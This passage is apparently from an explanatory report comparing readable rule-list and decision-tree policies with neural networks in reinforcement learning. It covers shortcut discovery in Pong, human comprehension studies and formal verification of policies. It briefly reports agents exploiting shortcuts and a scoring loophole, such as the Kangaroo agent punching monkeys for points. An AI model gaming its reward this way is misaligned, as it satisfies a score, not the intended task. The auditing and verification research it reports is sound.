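Testing could have exposed the same fault in a neural policy. The easiest test is to count the network's actions over ordinary runs. A count of zero for south would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a network that can fly south might never need to in this simulator. Reversing the fires would give a clear answer. Silva and colleagues wrote the simulator, so this would probably take only a small change and a few test runs. Thinking of the test is harder. An auditor who sees a tree with two of the four directions missing will think of it at once, but a network's good score gives an auditor no reason to try it.

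An auditor may also find rules whose purpose isn't clear from reading alone. In the same study, a tree for a small StarCraft II battle moves its units south-west while they attack. Silva and colleagues think the shared direction keeps the units together. It might also just suit this particular map, and an auditor would have to run games on other maps to find out.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

A shortcut in Pong went unnoticed until someone read a policy. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents that work in steps a person can inspect. The first step lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and the second computes relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. The researchers then train a decision tree to imitate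 the network, which is called *distillation*.

Delfosse and colleagues traced the path through the Pong tree that led to one move and found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed largely to ignore the ball. It still played well because the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

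An auditor can't tell from one path at one moment whether the whole policy works this way, so Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the tree agents and ordinary neural agents, which see only the screen, then played no better than random. The test is harsh because the opponent was always visible in training, but the game can be played without seeing it. When the researchers removed the opponent from the tree agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent could play both versions. It scored no worse in the original game, averaging 17.5 against 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent.

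Importance maps, the usual way of inspecting the neural agents, had been misleading. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, and they marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible way to play Pong. Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, although neural networks had been playing the Atari version since 2013.

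Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that the only way to show such shortcuts explicitly in a neural agent is to alter its environment. They describe how to build a gentler version of the Pong test, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The source code of the Atari games isn't publicly available, so they edit the game's memory while it runs. They read the ball's horizontal velocity from its memory cell and, while the ball is moving towards the agent, keep resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

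They did the same for more than 30 games, with over 200 variations. To check that the variations weren't simply harder, they had more than 120 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of 15 games. The neural agents mostly did much worse on the variations, and even IMPALA, the least affected, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

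Testing can expose shortcuts in neural policies without anyone reading them. The first such test takes a lot of work, but later ones take less because the variations are public and Blüml and colleagues used only 30 episodes per game for each agent. A drop in score still doesn't show what caused it. In Pong, reading the tree revealed the suspicious input, and a single well-chosen test then confirmed the suspicion for both the tree and the neural agents.

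A readable format doesn't prevent shortcuts, however. The tree agents in the same study lost about 20% overall, less than the others, but they also failed on many changes to the gameplay. To catch a shortcut, somebody has to read the tree and know the game well enough to notice that comparing the two paddles is odd.

An auditor can find some faults without reading the rules. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues show a tree that has learned to punch. Anyone could notice the same fault in a neural agent by watching it play for a minute. Reading helps most in cases like Pong, where the agent makes the right moves for the wrong reason and its ordinary games look fine.

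### Readable rules, opaque inputs

The Pong tree was readable because its inputs were already labelled as a "ball" and a "paddle". In these experiments, software read the objects' positions from the game's memory almost without error. A robot with a camera has no such memory and would probably need a neural network to detect objects. The rule "if the ball is above the paddle, move up" would then mean "if the network's output places the ball above the paddle, move up".

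The cleaning robot's rule "if an obstacle is nearer than 20 centimetres, turn away" may depend on a network that estimates the distance from a camera image. If the network fails to detect a glass door and outputs 300 centimetres, the robot drives into the door even though it applied its rules correctly. An auditor can trace the decision from the estimated distance to the action and check that the robot turns away for every estimate below 20 centimetres, but the rule list doesn't show which real scenes produce such an estimate. The set of camera images that trigger the rule is as hard to describe as the network itself.

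Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents can learn from imperfect object detection. They made the detector miss 5% of objects and added random errors, with a standard deviation of three pixels, to object positions. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose their actions with a neural network instead of a tree. Random errors are also a mild test, because a detector that always misses glass doors is more dangerous than one that is occasionally a few pixels off.

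Readable policies also seem to depend more than neural ones on well-prepared inputs. When the researchers removed the computed relations and left only the raw object positions, the tree agents got worse in six of nine games, while the neural agents got noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from raw positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold needs many tests to approximate it. A tree can therefore be short partly because its inputs already include relations such as distance.

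A rule's inputs can be hard to interpret even when no neural network is involved. Rule 5 of the best Ms. Pac-Man list requires a ghost density below 1.5. Each ghost adds to the density by an amount that falls linearly with distance, reaching zero at a distance of 10. If a ghost adds 1 at its own position, which the paper doesn't specify, a density of 1.5 could mean two ghosts 2.5 steps away or four ghosts a little over six steps away, which are very different situations for a player.

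A program can hide a whole policy behind a single command such as "predict the action". In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) account for this hidden work by *unfolding* policies, which means replacing the command with plain step-by-step code. They then measure how long the code takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and how much space it occupies, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, policies of the same type but very different sizes looked almost equally simple. After unfolding, trees scored as easier to trace than networks, but the full code for a small network could be shorter than the code for a tree with a similar number of parameters.

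By this standard, the six Ms. Pac-Man rules would be much longer, because unfolding them would add the code that finds the shortest route to a power dot, computes junction safety and decides which module takes priority. Kohler and colleagues' own unfolding is also incomplete. Their Atari policies start from a list of objects, and the measurement excludes the code that finds those objects on the screen.

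## Do people understand rule lists better than neural networks?

People can work out a single decision faster from a short rule list than from even a heavily simplified neural network. They are much worse at describing what a whole list does, because they forget that a later rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched. There is very little direct evidence on whether rule lists help people find faults.

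### Tracing a cart-pole policy

Silva and colleagues compared the formats directly on *cart-pole*, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In an online questionnaire, 15 people each worked with a decision tree, a rule list and a network. For each policy, they predicted what the agent would do in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was as an aid to decisions. The researchers also timed them.

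The tree and the list were policies from the training experiments, but the network was much simpler than a real one. Silva and colleagues made its weights binary and left out the activation functions, such as ReLU, between the layers. Without those functions, several layers can do no more than one, so each action's number is a weighted sum of the readings.

| Measure | All three formats | Tree against network | List against network |
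|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001 | t = 6.02, p < 0.0001 | t = 4.24, p < 0.0001 |
| Completion time | Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001 | z = −4.07, p < 0.0001 | z = −5.23, p < 0.0001 |

People rated both the tree and the list higher than the network and finished sooner with them. The F statistic compares the differences between formats with the leftover variation in people's ratings, and it would be around 1 if format made no difference. The Q statistic comes from ranking the three formats by speed for each person. With 15 people, its maximum is 30, which occurs when everyone has the same order, so 26 shows very close agreement.

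Judging by the test scores, people also seemed to like the tree slightly more but were quickest with the list. The paper doesn't test the tree against the list, and the gap in ratings looks too small to be significant with 15 people.

The results section gives ratings and times but not the number of correct predictions, so some people may have been fast but wrong. The simplified network makes the result more convincing in one way, because a real network would have taken longer to trace. Participants saw the full network at the end and consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

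But nobody needs to trace a network by hand, because an auditor can run it and get its action for any input at once. Tracing speed therefore matters mainly as a sign of understanding, and it may not be a very good one. Someone could trace five decisions of the Pong tree correctly without noticing that it compares the two paddles and makes little use of the ball.

Ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred tree-based explanations to two other kinds, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show that trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

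### What slows readers down

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and asked them about the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question showed unordered rules and three observations about an alien. People had to predict a recommendation that fits the rules, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one observation would change whether the suggestion was right.

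| Change to the rules | Range tested | Seconds added, medicines | Seconds added, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2 to 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts separately by name, instead of writing them out inside the rules | yes or no | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the observed conditions | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

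Repetition had no significant effect in either version. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of extra rules and longer outputs are significant only for medicines. (The paper's text says they are significant only for meals, but its table shows the reverse.)

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. Lage and colleagues expected that naming these combinations would help readers, as naming a piece of code helps programmers, but people were faster when the rules spelled the combinations out. So a longer condition can be easier to use than a short one containing a name the reader has to look up. In a fuller report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they explain that each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved little reading. Names may work better when readers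 already know them. For example, the term "junction safety" in the Ms. Pac-Man rules probably slows down a newcomer more than it does Szita and Lőrincz.

More complex rules didn't make people significantly less accurate, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to make predictions, and their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter or a fifth as high. Auditors often ask this kind of question, for instance whether the robot would still have scrubbed if its battery had been lower.

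These numbers come from people who were fairly comfortable with logic. Lage and colleagues kept only those who got all three questions right in one of two practice rounds, and they also set a limit on very slow answers. This left 367 of the 900 participants. Some of the others were probably rushing to collect the payment. The rules also had no order, so the experiments didn't measure the extra work of remembering which earlier rules had failed. The longest set had only ten rules, so the study didn't test whether each further rule would still add about a second. If it did, each decision would take about a minute and a half longer with a hundred rules than with ten.

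### Ordered lists against unordered sets

People often overlook how much the order of a rule list matters. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) trained an unordered rule set and an ordered list to diagnose diseases from patient records. They showed either the set or the list to each of 47 students from a Stanford data mining course. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote two short descriptions of the patients the rules would diagnose with a particular disease. Two judges marked the descriptions, and the researchers dropped those on which the judges disagreed.

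| Task | Measure | Unordered set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a disease | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| | Average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| | Average length | 31 words | 121 words |
| True or false | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The times and lengths for descriptions cover only the correct answers. Few descriptions of the list were correct, probably about seven, so the list's average time and length are rough. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

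The students' most common mistake with the list was to leave out the earlier rules, which is like saying that the cleaning robot scrubs whenever the dirt reading is above 5. Other students explained only one of several rules for a disease. In an example list from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the second, fourth and sixth rules all lead to a diagnosis of depression, with rules for other diseases in between. A correct description has to combine those three rules and exclude patients who match an earlier rule for another disease.

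Order is probably not the only reason for the gap. The two models came from different algorithms, and the one for the set was designed to keep rules short and avoid overlap. Students were also held to an easier standard for the set, because they apparently didn't have to describe the tie-breaking method used when two rules gave different diagnoses. A stricter experiment would write one policy in both formats, so that both made the same decisions. The unordered version would then need longer conditions, which might cancel some of its advantage.

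The true-or-false questions require the same kind of reasoning as a safety check, such as checking that a robot always turns away from near obstacles. One example asks whether a patient who smokes and has a respiratory illness must, according to the rules, have lung cancer. To answer, the student has to consider every patient with those two attributes, whatever their other attributes are. Students with the list got 18% of these questions wrong, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far too high an error rate for a safety guarantee.

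Even a correct trace of one decision can leave a reader with the wrong reason for it. *No silver bullet* gives an example with five yes-or-no inputs, x₁ to x₅:

1. If x₁ and x₂ are both false, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, output 1.
3. Otherwise, if all five are true, output 1.
4. Otherwise, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₄ is false, output 1.
5. Otherwise, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, output 1.
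6. Otherwise, output 0.

The output is 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are true. If x₃, x₄ and x₅ are also true, rule 3 outputs 1, and if any of them is false, one of the other rules does. A reader has to combine four rules to see this. Someone who traces the decision when all five inputs are true has no reason to look past rule 3, so the natural explanation is that the output is 1 because all five are true.

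One remedy is to write out the exact combination of conditions for each outcome, as a *decision table* does. The table of effective regions for the cleaning robot is a small example. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave people problems to solve with decision tables, binary trees, rules that tested single inputs, and "oblique" rules that tested weighted combinations of inputs. People did significantly better with tables on accuracy, speed and confidence, and also voted them the easiest to use. But Lage and colleagues cite an older experiment, on games, in which people preferred trees to tables. A table can also grow very large as the number of conditions rises.

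In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found decision trees at least as interpretable as rule-based alternatives. They recruited 46 graduate students who knew machine learning and could program. For a model that predicts diabetes risk, the students answered questions about a tree with 31 nodes and a rule list laid out as a program. They were asked how changing an input would affect a prediction and which groups of patients were at high risk. The study also covered a controller for cart-pole. It did not include a neural network in the comparison, so it does not show whether trees or rule lists are easier to understand than networks.

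### Noticing a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments on 3,800 people and found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing when it goes wrong.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the multipliers, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons, so the differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

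In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's numbers were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The model priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's numbers corrected this price less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

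In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model and then had a chance to revise. There was no significant difference between those who saw the numbers and those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the numbers corrected the price less, as before, but among those who were warned, there was no significant difference.

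Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers drew attention away from the apartment. Something similar could happen to an auditor who reviews a robot's decisions one by one with the winning rule highlighted. Confirming that the rule applied is easy and feels like progress, and the auditor may not notice that the situation was strange or that the rule was a bad one for it. The third and fourth experiments suggest two easy precautions, which are to have the auditor decide what the robot should do before seeing the rule and to have the software flag unusual readings.

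The experiments don't show that auditors should avoid reading models. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, the model was a weighted sum and not a rule list, and nobody asked them to search it for faults. The researchers found the weakness by reading the model. They saw how much it adds for a bathroom and invented an apartment that would expose the problem, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. An auditor who notices that no branch of the wildfire drone's tree ends in "fly south" does the same thing. Reading the rules before the policy goes into use may therefore help people more than reading them during each decision, though no experiment compared the two.

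### When the list is long

A 5,000-rule list is too long to be usefully readable. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that no format is easy to understand at every size. As Kohler and colleagues explain his argument, a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree. Lipton distinguishes the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. An action can be easy to work out even when the whole tree is hard to read, because a single decision uses only one path through it.

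The number of tests a reader must check in a rule list depends on where the matching rule is. With 31 tests, a balanced tree always reaches an answer after five, but a list may need all 31. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), a study with 69 respondents, considers the depth of a tree's endpoints as a measure of how hard the tree is to understand. A list is the deepest tree that a given number of tests can form. The average number of tests checked can still be low if the first few rules handle most situations, so it helps to put common cases near the top where the policy allows it.

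Reading the whole policy gets harder much faster as rules are added. Writing out the effective regions of n rules with one test each, plus the default, takes up to n(n + 3)/2 tests, or 5,150 for 100 rules. By comparison, a small network with four inputs, eight hidden units and two actions has only 58 weights and biases in total.

A network that fits on a page can still be hard to understand, though. The 58 numbers would give a reader little idea of what the agent does, because each hidden unit can mix all four readings. A reader of the long list can at least pick out one rule and learn something about one kind of situation. Lipton is right that writing a policy as rules is not enough to make it readable, but it doesn't follow that small networks are readable.

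Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results also suggest that even a small model can overwhelm people. In their first two experiments, people who could see all the numbers of the eight-feature model were worse at predicting its output than people who saw none. Rules require comparisons, which are easier to do in one's head than multiplications, so this limit probably doesn't carry over directly to rules. Lage and colleagues' participants coped with ten rules without a clear loss of accuracy. A list must stop being useful to a human reader somewhere between ten rules and several thousand, but these experiments don't show where.

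### A test of fault-finding

Tracing a single decision is the only one of the three auditing tasks for which human evidence compares rule lists with a network, and that evidence comes from 15 people. The descriptions that Lakkaraju and colleagues collected test surveying a whole policy, and their true-or-false questions are a small test of checking a property over many cases, but both compare one kind of rules with another. None of these experiments asked people to follow an agent through a sequence of actions, where a choice that looks sensible can cause trouble ten steps later.

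Most of the models were not agents either. Only Silva and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues used a policy that acts in an environment, and both used a cart-pole controller with two possible actions. Researchers have built many readable policies since then. The survey by Saulières, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 14 works that express policies as rules and 27 that use decision trees. In more recent work on agents, Kohler and colleagues replaced human readers with computed measures because user studies are expensive. Blüml and colleagues did recruit people in 2025, but these participants played the games themselves and did not read any policies.

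A better experiment would plant faults in a policy, such as dependence on the wrong paddle, then give one group of auditors the rule list and another a network with the same behaviour. It would count how many faults each group finds in an hour. Both groups could run their policy on any situation they liked, as a competent auditor would when examining a network. Tracing the network by hand biases the comparison in favour of the rule list.

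## What can be proved about a rule list that is hard to prove about a network?

A solver can prove that a short rule list never takes a forbidden action in a given kind of situation, and the check is usually quick. In 2017, proving the same kind of property about a mid-sized network could take hours or days, though network verifiers have improved a lot since. In the worst case the two problems are about equally hard, so the advantage of a rule list comes mainly from its size and structure. Proving that an agent stays safe over hundreds of steps is hard whether its policy is a rule list or a network.

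### Checking a rule list

Suppose a small delivery vehicle must never accelerate when an obstacle is within two metres. It reads its speed v in metres per second, the distance d to the nearest obstacle in metres, and whether the traffic light ahead is green.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v above 8 | brake |
| 2 | light green and v below 3 | accelerate |
| 3 | d at most 2 | brake |
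| default | (always true) | accelerate |

Only rule 2 and the default accelerate, so only they can violate the property. For each of them, the auditor combines the rule's effective region with the danger condition, d ≤ 2, and looks for readings that satisfy everything at once. For rule 2 this gives

v ≤ 8 AND green AND v < 3 AND d ≤ 2

A green light with v = 0 and d = 1 satisfies it, so the check fails. These readings are a counterexample: the vehicle is waiting at a light with a pedestrian one metre ahead, the light turns green, and the vehicle accelerates. For the default, the formula is

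v ≤ 8 AND NOT (green AND v < 3) AND d > 2 AND d ≤ 2

No distance is both above 2 and at most 2, so the default is safe.

Swapping rules 2 and 3 fixes the fault. The green-light rule now acts only when d > 2, so its formula has no solution either. This proves the property for every combination of readings, including those nobody thought to test.

With three rules, a reader can do this by hand. For longer lists, an auditor can give the formulas to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for yes-or-no values that make a formula true, or to an *SMT solver*, which also handles numbers. Checking a property takes one query for each rule whose action the property forbids. Without the danger condition, the same query finds unreachable rules, such as the last two in the best Ms. Pac-Man list under first-match order.

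The solver allows any combination of readings, including ones that could not occur in practice. If the vehicle also had a bumper switch, a counterexample might have the switch pressed while the nearest obstacle is 50 metres away. The auditor can rule out such cases by adding a constraint, but the proof then depends on the real sensors satisfying it.

### Why a long list can be hard to check

The difficulty comes from the earlier rules. A rule with the condition "a AND b AND c" does not fire when "NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT c" is true. Logicians call this kind of OR a *clause*. The solver has to choose which of the three tests fails, and its choices for different rules can conflict.

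Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a list can ever produce a given output is NP-complete. Their proof turns any formula made of clauses into a rule list. Take

(x OR y OR NOT z) AND (NOT x OR z OR w)

and write one rule for each clause that fires when the clause is false:

1. If x and y are false and z is true, stop.
2. If x is true and z and w are false, stop.
3. Otherwise, go.

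The agent goes exactly when both clauses are true, so deciding whether it can ever go means deciding whether the formula has a solution. This is *Boolean satisfiability*, the standard NP-complete problem. Running the list on a proposed solution checks it quickly. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can find solutions for all such lists in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length.

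The problem becomes easy when no rule has more than two tests. The clause NOT a OR NOT b means that if a is true, b must be false, so each choice forces the next and a wrong choice soon leads to a contradiction. This is *2-SAT*, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The problem stays easy with thresholds if each test compares one reading with a fixed number, because a fact such as "v below 3 implies v below 8" is also a clause with two parts. It also stays easy if the danger condition joins such tests with AND. The randomly generated Ms. Pac-Man rules had two tests each, so first-match lists of them fall in this class if the module switches count as inputs.

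Even large decision trees are easy to check for their size. Each path from the top of a tree to an action is a series of tests joined by AND, so a program can check each path separately. For each reading, it only has to see whether the path's lower limit conflicts with its upper limit. A rule list with one simple test per rule is also a tree, so it is just as easy to check. Lists with longer conditions are harder because a few rules can be equivalent to a very large tree.

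### Checking a network

Verifying a network with relu neurons is NP-complete too, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved by building satisfiability problems out of neurons. Suppose q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, each 0 for false or 1 for true. The network computes

y = 1 − relu(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true. Adding up y over all n clauses gives n exactly when every clause is true. Asking whether the output can reach n is then the same satisfiability question. A few extra neurons force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.

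NP-completeness describes how fast the work can grow with size in the worst case, so a particular small policy may still be easy to check. Each relu neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a solver may have to try both. The networks that Katz and colleagues tested have 300 such neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. A rule fails when any one of its tests fails, so a solver checking whether ten rules with three tests each can all fail has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to try.

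Solvers skip most of these combinations in practice. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. But each remaining case in a network is a large system of linear inequalities, because every neuron depends on a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. With threshold rules, the solver mostly compares pairs of numbers.

The 45 networks in the study were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder as input, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn left or right. Most of the networks' properties have the same form as the vehicle's.

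| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | proved for 42 networks each | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
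| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer for the one network tested | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

These times are now badly out of date. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the contest reused the ten ACAS Xu properties as 186 separate problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output over a range of inputs. If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, using a graphics processor for speed. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Some of the networks had tens of millions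 of parameters, though many problems on large networks cover only a small range of inputs.

Verifiers can also be wrong. One of the 2025 benchmarks checks for errors by turning 100 satisfiability formulas with known answers into networks. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could give a different output on different hardware and no longer violate the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for the 2026 contest, which α,β-CROWN also won. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't be used against a rival tool that reports a proof. Rule lists largely avoid rounding problems, since comparing a reading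 with a threshold involves no arithmetic to round.

Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem, but for a small controller with a handful of inputs, such proofs, though still hard, are now practical.

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

Some researchers define interpretability by how hard such questions are to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, count one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions fall in a lower complexity class. They compared decision trees (and a generalisation of them), single-layer linear models and relu networks, all with yes-or-no inputs.

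The study did not include rule lists, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's construction shows how hard these questions are for them. When a list is built from a formula and an observation makes the agent stop, deciding whether any change to the inputs would make it go is the satisfiability problem. Deciding whether the agent stops on every input means deciding whether the formula has no solution, and counting the observations that make it go means counting the formula's solutions.

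| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Relu network | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change it? | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

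A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped. #P-complete problems are the counting versions, which computer scientists believe are even harder. Measured by computational complexity, rule lists with long conditions are no more interpretable than networks.

That verdict is correct for worst cases, but it is a weak reason to treat six rules and 13,000 weights as equally readable. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to capture what people mean by interpretability, and they point out that their analysis covers only the worst case and depends on which questions one picks. For example, finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for trees, but fast for linear models. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to whole models, again comparing trees, linear models and networks.

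### The shortest reason for an action

The rule that fired can suggest the wrong reason for an action, as in the earlier list with five yes-or-no inputs. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva define an explanation as a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. The set must be minimal, so that leaving out any of its inputs breaks the guarantee. One of their examples has five inputs, each with the value 0, 1 or 2:

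1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, output "no".
2. Otherwise, if x₃ is not 1, output "yes".
3. Otherwise, output "no".

When every input is 1, rule 1 fires and outputs "no". This output has two minimal explanations. The natural one is that x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the shorter one is that x₃ is 1. x₃ = 1 is enough because it stops rule 2 from firing, and both of the other rules output "no".

They also compute *contrastive* explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs that someone could change to get a different output. Here x₃ has to change together with either x₁ or x₂. An auditor who believes the first explanation might expect changing x₁ alone to be enough.

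In another of their lists, the rule that fires has four conditions, but two of the four inputs are enough to guarantee the output. So a list can look transparent even when the reasons read from it are longer than necessary.

Finding even one minimal explanation is NP-hard for rule lists but takes polynomial time for decision trees. To see how much this matters in practice, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists on data from 72 datasets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the formulas given to the solver had up to 3.9 million clauses. On a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes per list, the solver found every minimal explanation of every decision for all 360 lists. They left out algorithms that produce very short lists, because lists with only a couple of rules would have been too easy to explain to be interesting.

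These lists classified data rather than controlling agents, but the method needs only the rules and an observation, so it should work for policies too. It would give an auditor a reason that is guaranteed to be sufficient and to contain nothing superfluous, which tracing a decision doesn't provide.

### Turning a network into a tree that a solver can check

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then distil it into a decision tree for a solver to check. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

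1. Play with the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Record what the network would do in each state visited, and add this to the data.
3. Draw a sample from the data that favours states where a mistake is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. Playing with the tree matters because a tree that makes small mistakes ends up in states that the network would never have reached, and it has to learn what to do there. In step 3, the weight of a state s is

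V(s) − minimum over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward the network would collect from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first. In cart-pole, the weight is small when the pole is steady and large when one wrong push would make it fall. The weighting keeps the trees small. In Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

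Bastani and colleagues then checked four properties:

| Policy | Property | Time | Needs a model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | small changes in the readings don't change the action | under 2.9 seconds for each of five states | no |
| Toy Pong, 31 nodes | the ball never gets past the paddle | under 5 seconds | yes |
| Cart-pole | the pole stays up for the first 10 steps | 1.5 seconds | yes |
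| Cart-pole, 3 nodes with a formula at each end | the pole settles into balance from nearby starting positions | 3.9 seconds | yes |

One study compared trees with networks on how far the readings can move from a given state before the policy's action changes. It calculated this limit for a tree, then ran Katz and colleagues' solver on a network at the same five states. The solver took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. It located the limit only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. A faster modern verifier would probably narrow this gap, and the network was trained separately, so the two policies don't behave identically.

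A policy can be easy to verify without being readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this, because its trees can be too deep for people to follow.

### Properties over many steps

The solver also needs a model of the environment to check a property of whole trajectories, such as "never hit an obstacle". A rule that brakes two metres from an obstacle fails if the vehicle needs five metres to stop, and the rules don't include the stopping distance. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent.

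The proof that the ball never gets past the paddle uses a solver that takes the equations of motion and the tree as input. The solver only has to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position.

The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, yet the solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that unsafe behaviour in networks under rare conditions can likewise escape testing. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action and slightly lengthening the paddle. The solver proved that each of them works. The original network didn't fail in this case, but the researchers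 had no way of knowing whether it failed in others.

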